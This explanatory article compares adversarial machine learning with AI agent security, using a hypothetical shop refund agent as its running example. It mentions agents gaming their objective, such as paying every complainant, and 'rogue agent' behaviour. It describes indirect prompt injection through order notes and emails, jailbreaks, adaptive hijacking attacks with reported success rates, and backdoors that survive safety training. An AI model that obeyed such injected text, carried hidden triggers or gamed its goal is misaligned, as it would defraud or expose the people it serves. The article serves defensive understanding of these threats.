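# Adversarial machine learning and AI agent security: how the two fields differ and how the risk of agents is managed

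## Models, agents and the two fields that study their security

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and of defences against them. It developed around programs that classify things, such as spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems. Agent security is a younger field that studies what can go wrong when programs can act, for example when someone gives a language model a mailbox, a set of credentials and permission to use them. It also covers harm that an agent causes when no attacker is involved.

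The two fields share attacks, methods and a fair number of researchers, but they study different kinds of failure. An email to a small online shop can illustrate the difference.

### One mail, handled twice

A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and that she would like her money back.

The mail first goes through a spam filter. The filter is a model, which here means a mathematical function whose internal numbers (its parameters) come from training on examples. An older kind of program would follow rules that a programmer wrote. To train the filter, people labeled thousands of mails as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusted the parameters until the function's answers mostly agreed with the labels. The filter computes a score from the text of the kettle mail, and the mail program uses the score only to choose between the inbox and the junk folder. If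 the score is wrong, a clerk reads an unwanted advertisement or finds the complaint in the junk folder two days late.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this kind of AI predictive. It distinguishes predictive AI from generative AI, whose models produce text, images or other content, and classifies attacks on each separately.

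Now suppose that the shop uses an agent to do the clerk's job. An agent is a software system that repeatedly prompts a generative model, carries out the actions that the model's output selects, and feeds the results back to the model. Here the model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Like the spam filter, it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The agent can act because of its scaffold, the software around the model that provides tools, memory and instructions. A tool is a function that the agent can call. The shop's agent has four tools, which let it read the mailbox, look up an order, issue a refund and send an email.

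The scaffold puts the shop's refund policy, the list of tools and the email about the kettle into one prompt. The model's output names the lookup tool and gives order 4417 as its input. The scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result (name, address, a price of €38, a delivery date of last Tuesday) to the next prompt. The next output calls for a refund of €38, the scaffold passes the request to the payment provider, and the money leaves the shop's account. The final output contains a polite reply, which the mail tool sends. This sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory.

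An agent should be judged by its whole trajectory, because individually harmless steps can be harmful together. For example, an agent that looks up one customer's order and emails the result to a different customer leaks data, though each step on its own would pass inspection.

The boundary between chatbots and agents is somewhat unclear, since a chatbot that searches a few documents also has software around it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) offers a workable distinction. It covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots and document-retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. A system that can issue refunds is clearly an agent by this standard.

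### What an attacker wants, and what there is to protect

Judging whether a model or an agent is secure first requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what needs protection. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of adversarial machine learning's early years, Biggio and Roli (2017) build their threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before working out the best attack.

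A spammer trying to get past a spam filter wants an advertisement to reach the inbox. He may know or guess that the filter gives weight to particular words. He can rewrite his own mail however he likes, as long as people can still read it and buy what it advertises.

With the refund agent, the same man can still only write an email, but he could gain much more because his text is now two steps away from the payment provider. He might claim money for a kettle he never bought, hide instructions in the email in the hope that the agent carries them out, or try to find out what the order database holds about someone else. The hostile text could also come from someone other than the person whose complaint the agent is handling. It could be in a comment field on an order, or on a web page if the shop later adds a browsing tool.

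Computer security sorts the things worth protecting under three properties, and the refund agent can lose each of them:

- **Confidentiality** means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. The agent breaches it by pasting another customer's address and order history into a reply.
- **Integrity** means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intends. The agent breaches it by paying a refund that the shop does not owe, or by changing an order record so that an unreturned kettle counts as returned.
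- **Availability** means that the service works when people need it. A mail that sends the agent through lookup after lookup, until the month's budget for model calls is gone, leaves every honest customer waiting.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning use the same scheme, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that they tend to write "privacy" where the rest of computer security writes "confidentiality". For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add another category, misuse, for attacks that bypass a developer's limits on how people may use the model.

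There is a subtler difference in how the violations are defined. The taxonomy defines an attack on integrity or availability as deliberate interference with the system, which assumes an adversary. Yet without any adversary, the refund agent could mix up two customers with the same surname and send one the other's address. The customer whose address was sent would suffer the same breach of confidentiality as if an attacker had caused it. Or the shop could instruct the agent to keep complaints low, and the agent could find that the surest way is to pay everyone who complains. This is usually called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose.

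Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from the scope of their taxonomy and of the literature it covers. This is reasonable for a field about attacks. NIST's request for information, by contrast, explicitly asked about uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Managing a risk, as opposed to listing attacks

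The shop needs some idea of risk before it can decide whether to switch the agent on, because even a complete list of attacks is not enough. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of both how much a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be if the event occurred.

Risk management is a repeated process for dealing with this. The shop identifies what could go wrong, with or without an attacker, and estimates how often each problem might happen and how much damage it would do. It treats the risks that look too large, for instance by taking a tool away from the agent, capping refunds, or asking a clerk to approve unusual cases. It monitors the agent in use, because customers, fraudsters and model versions change. The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk, and someone with the authority to do so must either accept it or leave the job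 to a clerk.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 emails a month, one email in a thousand is an attempt at fraud, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A researcher who tests attacks would report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated threat model, here one in ten. The shop's estimate also includes the number of attempts and the size of the loss. It can expect one false refund a month on average. If the scaffold blocks every refund above €50 until a clerk approves it, false refunds cost the shop at most €50 in an average month, which a sensible owner might accept.

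Now let the attack that succeeds be one that copies out the entire customer database. The success rate is still one in ten and it still happens about once a month, but no owner could live with it. The remedy has little to do with the model, too. The shop would restrict the lookup tool to the one order that the mail concerns, and the worst case would shrink from every customer to one. (Fraudsters also do not stay at one mail in a thousand once word gets round that the shop pays, which is a fair argument for the monitoring step.)

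The catalogue of attacks still helps organisations identify risks, since one that has never heard of instructions hidden in email will not list them as a risk. But Vassilev and colleagues say they deliberately leave aside how organisations should make decisions about AI systems given known attacks and imperfect defences. They also recommend no acceptable level of risk because, they say, that depends too much on how a system is used.

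### How the two fields came about

Adversarial machine learning began with spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2004 paper, reported that early spam had predictable subject lines such as MAKE MONEY FAST, and that spammers had since learned to add common English words and nonsense to their messages to confuse filters that counted words. Dalvi and colleagues studied this trick formally the same year, and Lowd and Meek followed soon after. They showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature, while leaving the message readable.

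Biggio and Roli date the start of adversarial machine learning to work in 2004 on evasion, in which an attacker changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data, model weights or stored data so that the system later behaves in a way that serves the attacker. Researchers demonstrated poisoning in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against a spam filter.

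In 2005, spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where text-based filters could not detect it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracted text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images in random noise. Biggio and Roli remark that this made them look rather like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out spam bots.

The field became famous through work on image recognition. Around 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found a general method for computing small input changes that make a model fail. Szegedy's group used it on deep neural networks for image recognition and showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could make the network mistake one object for another. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 references on the subject between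 2021 and July 2024. Biggio and Roli complained in 2017 that many newcomers dated the subject from 2014 and were rediscovering things that the spam researchers knew. Researchers in agent security could easily make the same mistake of overlooking earlier work.

The nearest thing agent security has to a starting point is a paper from February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*. In it, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. Their approach differed from earlier adversarial machine learning in two ways. They organised the dangers by familiar computer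 security threats (data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware) and paid less attention to attack technique, and they stressed that attackers need hardly any machine learning skill. They still counted prompt injection as part of machine learning security in the broad sense.

NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks at length and has a separate section on indirect prompt injection. It devotes two paragraphs to the security of agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues observe that research focused specifically on agents "is still in its early stages".

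Separate guidance for agents soon followed. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of software security risks, added a top ten for agents to the one it already had for language model applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the new list as a response to real incidents. The first entry covers attackers who hijack an agent's goal, and the last, "rogue agents", covers misaligned, concealed or self-directed behaviour that needs no attacker. The two fields still share some experts, since two of the six people who wrote NIST's taxonomy sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents.

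On 8 January 2026, CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI systems, published the US government's request for information on agent security. The request drew more than 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), and NIST plans to use them to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents pose novel threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The respondents chose to write in, so their answers are better evidence of practitioners' opinions than of the size of the danger.

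Guidance on what to do has since begun to appear beside the lists. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to keep reassessing, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. On 16 October NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. Their new term, "control incident", covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an action that results from a prompt injection does not count, because an adversary did instruct it. (The document writes "super intelligence" for AI, the term that a September 2026 executive order prescribes for federal agencies, and CAISI itself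 now has a longer name to match.)

Official definitions have adopted the research literature's distinction between harm with an attacker and harm without one. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have studied the first kind for two decades. How many of their attacks, defences and testing practices still apply when the model is part of an agent with tools and a budget? What permissions, monitoring and human judgement must an organisation add to manage the risk of the whole system?

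## How adversarial machine learning models attack and defence

Suppose the shop's spam filter catches 99 of every 100 spam emails in a test. That figure measures how the filter does on average spam, and is a poor guide to how well it will stop a spammer who keeps rewriting one email until it gets through.

Adversarial machine learning judges a model by its worst case. A researcher specifies a threat model, then searches for the most damaging change it allows, usually with the same kind of numerical optimisation that trained the model. The defender works within the same threat model and tries to make that worst case as mild as possible.

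### Stating what the attacker can do

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as making a face recognition system identify the attacker as a specific employee. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks, even though few spammers have that much knowledge, because a defence that withstands them will also withstand attackers who know less.

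The attacks available to an attacker depend on what he can change. If he can only edit the mail he sends, he can attempt evasion. Adding examples to the training data lets him attempt poisoning, even if he doesn't control their labels. Query access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs, is enough for most attacks on privacy.

None of this predicts what attackers will actually do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind them had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not run any optimisation. The balance of the literature is similar. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats to machine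 learning systems, of which 55 came from peer-reviewed papers and 38 from two databases of incidents. (A language model did the extraction, so the counts are probably rough.)

### Evasion as a search for the worst input

A hypothetical spam filter multiplies each of 1,000 features of an email by a weight, adds the results, and labels the email spam if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The attacker can change each feature by at most e = 0.1.

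His best plan is simple. He lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, each by the full 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all thousand changes push in the same direction, so together they lower it by 1.0. A mail that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and goes to the inbox. For any linear model, the largest possible shift is

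e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

that is, e times the sum of the absolute weights.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the typical shift would be about 0.001 × √1000, or 0.03. An engineer who tested the filter with random noise would conclude that it was very stable, but an attacker could cause a shift about thirty times as large.

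Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why tiny changes to images fool classifiers. Even if the limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed, the total shift grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by up to a quarter of the range from white to black raised the error rate to 99%.

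A neural network has no single list of weights that gives the directions, but an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input feature. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every feature by e in whichever direction increases the loss, and it needs only one gradient computation. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

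They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on this when it tested the assumption and found that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above therefore fully explains why linear models fail, but it is at best part of the explanation for deep networks, even though the attack based on it works against them.

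Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put evasion in the general form that much of the field now uses. The attacker solves

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and δ the change to the input. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than e. The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a small step that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest point in S if the step went outside it, and repeats.

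Such a search finds a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist.

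The choice of S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, deserves at least as much scrutiny as the search. For images, a small limit on the change to each pixel is used as a proxy for "looks the same to a person". Spam has no such natural limit, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts and the edited message must still sell something. Malware must still run after the attacker edits it. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods borrowed from images often produce network traffic that could not exist.

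Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, and recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a separate model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. This frequently works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

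### Training against the attack

The matching defence is adversarial training. In Mądry and colleagues' notation, the defender looks for parameters that solve

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier. In practice, the training program attacks each example in a batch using the model's current parameters, keeps the correct labels, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked examples. It repeats this for each batch. The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a many-step attack.

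Adversarial training makes networks much more resistant to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training against their one-step attack, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained against the stronger search and reached more than 89% accuracy on attacked digits and 46% on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

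If the inner maximum were small for every example, no permitted attack on those examples could succeed. But training only approximates that maximum, so it provides good evidence of robustness but not proof. The model also isn't trained against attacks outside S, such as rotating the picture when S only limits pixel values.

### Corrupting what the model learns

Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. Researchers often write them as one optimisation problem inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the training examples that best serve the attack, and the inner problem is the defender's training run.

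A 2008 attack on a spam filter filled spam with long runs of words from ordinary mail. Once the filter trained on these messages, it treated the ordinary words as signs of spam and began to junk legitimate mail. This attack on availability makes the filter useless, but the owner will soon notice because accuracy drops for everyone.

A backdoor is harder to notice because inputs without the attacker's trigger do not reveal it. BadNets (2017) added a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The network learned to associate the patch with that class, so anyone who later added the patch to a picture could produce the wrong answer. Clean-label versions do not require control of the labels, so they suit cases where someone else does the labelling, but they usually need more poisoned examples.

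Large language models learn from text that no single organisation controls. Vassilev and colleagues note that many big training sets are lists of links to other people's servers, and that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of such a set. In a set of slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) says an attacker needs to control about 0.001% of the data. In a collection of a billion documents that would be 10,000 documents, which one determined person could write with some automation. He cites no experiment for the figure, and it probably depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Making a model worse at everything should take far more documents than planting a backdoor that responds to a rare phrase, because few honest examples contain that phrase.

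Poisoning is also hard to undo. In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoned behaviour can survive later safety training, and that an attacker can then trigger it on demand. They also describe an attack through quantization, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware by storing its parameters with fewer bits. The attacker prepares a language model that appears harmless in safety tests at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantizes it.

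Defenders try to filter suspicious examples out of the training data or inspect the finished model for triggers. Both approaches rely on guesses about what the poison looks like. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, an email filter that has learned to accept messages with a certain footer may have a backdoor, or the footer may belong to an honest supplier.

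### Extracting data and models

Attacks on privacy mostly need only query access. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so one simple and effective method is to compute the loss on the record and guess that it was included if the loss is below the average for training examples. A more careful attacker trains several models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

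Related attacks reconstruct training records or infer facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of people in it who have a sensitive attribute.

The main defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Its pure form requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and practitioners often choose large values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census release, with ε = 19.61. Taken at face value, that permits a factor of more than 300 million, which guarantees very little. They therefore also recommend auditing, in which the developer plants made-up records in the training data and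 measures how easily an attack detects them.

In model extraction, the attacker tries to recover the model itself. Anyone who can choose the feature values given to the linear filter from earlier and see its scores can work out its parameters. An input with every feature at zero reveals the constant term, if there is one, and an input with a single feature set to 1 then reveals that feature's weight. The attacker can recover every parameter this way in 1,001 queries.

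Neural networks are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even recovering a model with the same behaviour is computationally intractable in general. But an attacker usually needs only an approximate copy. Researchers trying to get past Proofpoint's commercial email protection trained a shadow model and used what they learned from it against the real system. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

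### Why a defence has to face an attack made for it

Defensive distillation shows how a weak defence can look strong. The method trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network, with a setting that makes the new network's answers extremely confident. At such confidence the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so attacks that follow the gradient fail. Adversarial examples still exist close to the original images, and Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by finding them. Their attack used the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities, where the gradient was still usable.

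An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Poor searches are especially likely with attacks that existed before the defence, since the defence's inventor designed it with them in mind. Researchers therefore came to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. For example, if the defence contains a step that blocks the gradient, an adaptive attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then check the result against the real system. This technique alone defeated several published defences.

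In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know the detector existed. Another group later bypassed 13 more defences, using an attack designed for each one.

Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to try seriously to break it themselves. This is sound advice, but the inventor of a defence has the least to gain from finding its flaws. Mądry and colleagues did better than most by publishing their code and inviting others to attack their networks. The same conflict of interest now arises in tests of defences against prompt injection.

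### Certificates

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits will succeed. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the strongest guarantee the method can give.

Start with any classifier f. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel, ask f for a label, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. The noise has standard deviation σ (sigma), which the defender chooses. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common label under this noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every changed image x + δ, provided that the Euclidean length of δ is less than

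R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The only known fact about f is that it gives label A to 90% of the original cloud, so the proof assumes the least favourable f for which this is true. That f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The share of copies it labels A falls to Φ(1.28 − (length of δ)/0.5), which reaches one half when the length is 0.64. Any shorter change leaves A in the majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no distance larger than R can be certified without knowing more about f.

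The certificate is strong in one respect, since it assumes nothing at all about how f works. Its promise is narrow in several others:

- It covers the smoothed classifier g. The original f may be as fragile as ever, so the defender has to deploy g and pay for the repeated evaluations.
- It promises a constant answer, which need not be correct. A cat that g calls a dog can have a certified radius of 0.64 as a dog.
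- It limits the Euclidean length of the change. The attack on the linear filter moved 1,000 features by 0.1 each, which is a length of about 3.2, five times too long for this certificate to cover. Rotating an image or sticking something on a road sign can easily exceed the limit as well.
- It holds with high probability, because the defender has to estimate pA from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds.
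- In use, g also works from samples and abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can force many abstentions with a change slightly shorter than R.

Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show how much certification reduced accuracy in 2019. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full brightness range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range.

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images both correct and certified |
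|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Later researchers have tried to improve randomized smoothing. Some clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise, and then pass them to an ordinary accurate classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on certified regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results on smoothing. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the sampling step, which is a bottleneck. Cohen and colleagues' method needs about 100,000 samples to certify a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence, even for an f that always gives the same label.

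Certificates exist for poisoning too. One method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An inserted email ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 70 of 100 models classify a message as spam and 30 do not, an attacker who adds 19 poisoned emails can at worst bring the vote to 51 against 49, so the message is still classified as spam. The drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that such methods still need work before they suit very large models, which are expensive to train even once.

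### What the theory rules out

In the ImageNet results, more noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy on unchanged images from 67% to 44%. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, and advise organisations to compare defences on both. Its size depends on the data, the training method and the set S. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no trade-off on handwritten digits, where adversarial training reduced the error rate on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. People correctly label both clean images and imperceptibly altered ones, so classifiers that do well on both are possible, but they are difficult to train.

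Because robust classification is hard, a defender might try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier that handles changes half as large. The proof starts with a detector and a classifier that together either reject or correctly classify every input changed by up to a distance ε (unrelated to the privacy parameter). When an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2, the defender can search all points within ε/2 of the changed input for one that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts clean inputs, at least one such point exists, because the clean original is in that region. Any accepted point there is within ε of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly, and the defender can use that label for the changed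 input.

Vassilev and colleagues summarise the theorem by calling detection equivalent to robust classification, which slightly overstates it. The resulting classifier is robust at only half the detector's distance, and its search could take impossibly long, so someone might still build a practical detector without being able to build a practical classifier. Tramèr recommends using the theorem to check detection claims that seem too good to be true. He applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

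Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a language model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would therefore leave the model open to attack.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. It treats the model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one not, with starting odds of a million to one in favour of the good one. The attacker fills the prompt with sentences that the bad writer would be ten times as likely to produce. If the model continues text in whichever voice best fits the prompt, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad writer by ten. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one in favour of the bad writer.

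The calculation assumes that the bad behaviour has a recognisable style of its own, that the prompt can grow as long as necessary, and that the model keeps treating the attacker's sentences as evidence about which voice to use. A developer could try to break any of these assumptions, for instance by limiting the length of prompts. Removing the behaviour entirely is harder, because language models ordinarily give every possible next word at least a tiny probability.

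Impossibility theorems of this kind show that an attack prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long it must be. They therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one in Vassilev's slides, which is that such results make security "intractable". Vassilev and colleagues themselves say that testing before release can still make an attack require more resources than many attackers will commit.

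Still, no one has a good definition of a small change to a prompt, and the rest of the field relies on having one for its inputs. A certificate, for example, needs a set S small enough to reason about. In one attack on chatbots, the attacker drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refused the request when the word was in plain English and answered it when the word was drawn. The two prompts mean the same thing, even though many of their characters differ.

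## Indirect prompt injection, where the two fields meet

The chatbot's own user drew the forbidden word, so that attack was a jailbreak, an attempt by a user to get past the developer's limits. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. If the agent carries out the hidden instructions, the attacker has hijacked it.

An injection is a form of evasion in which the wrong output is an action. The resulting loss, such as money sent to the wrong account or a copied database, is familiar to any bank or IT department.

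### One channel for instructions and data

The shop's refund policy, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model in one prompt, a long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and repeats the process. No part of the calculation is reserved for commands. The refund policy affects the output because training has made the model likely to continue such a text in a way that complies with the policy, and the customer's email affects the output through the same process.

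Developers put markers around each part of the prompt to show where it came from. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned a tendency to follow them that isn't guaranteed to hold. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which presents data from a public challenge to inject instructions into emails, attributes the attacks to language models' inherently limited ability to tell instructions from data.

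Suppose an attacker places an order and fills its delivery note with text that looks like instructions the agent should follow. When the agent later looks up the order, a legitimate step, the scaffold pastes the result, including the note, into the next prompt. If the note shifts the model's output probabilities far enough, the next output contains a call to the refund tool or the mail tool, with values the attacker chose. The scaffold handles this like any other tool call and runs it with the shop's credentials, even though the attacker never had access to the shop's systems.

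CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes agent hijacking as the latest version of a problem that arises whenever a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Websites had the same problem when attackers typed database commands into search boxes. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Current language models have no separate input for untrusted text.

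The shop also cannot delete every instruction from incoming mail. "Please refund me" is a request from an outsider, and the agent should act on it when the policy allows. Outside text has to influence what the agent does for the agent to be useful, so safety depends on keeping that influence within what the shop would want.

### What the older formula leaves undefined

Mądry and colleagues' formula for evasion requires a set S of permitted changes and a correct answer y, both of which are hard to specify for a prompt injection.

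A spammer had to keep his advertisement readable, which limited his changes somewhat, but injected text doesn't have to preserve anything. Someone who controls a product review can replace all of it, and often no person will ever read the result, so S contains almost every text that fits in the field. That set is far too large for adversarial training to search, and there is no radius within which a certificate could guarantee robustness.

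The correct label for a photograph of a cat is the same whoever is asking, but deleting a file is correct only if the user asked for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a successful injection that presented deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting under a supposed company policy. Some companies do have such policies, and a filter that receives only the injected text can't determine whether this company is one of them.

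Researchers avoid the difficulty in tests by deciding beforehand what counts as a hijack. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, pairs each user task with an attacker task that the user clearly wouldn't want done. The agent has been hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. This makes hijacks easy to measure in tests, but an agent in a real office has no list of forbidden outcomes to check against.

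### Searching for text that works

The habit of searching for the worst input carries over well from adversarial machine learning to agent security, though the best search methods have changed. Attackers of image classifiers can follow a gradient because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradient attacks on language models have to estimate a direction among the numbers that represent tokens and then jump to the nearest real token, which may have a quite different effect. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable.

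Programs that work on the text directly had more success. In one, a language model proposes changes to the most successful attacks so far, and a genetic algorithm keeps the best. In another, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, with the target's behaviour as the reward.

People are still very good at writing prompt injections. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets hundreds of people against one program. In image recognition, a simple algorithm easily beats any human attacker, so in this respect injection is closer to ordinary computer security than to the study of adversarial examples.

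Adaptive attacks are just as necessary for testing agents. CAISI ran AgentDojo's hijacking scenarios on agents that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the hardest models to hijack at the time. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they were not designed for.

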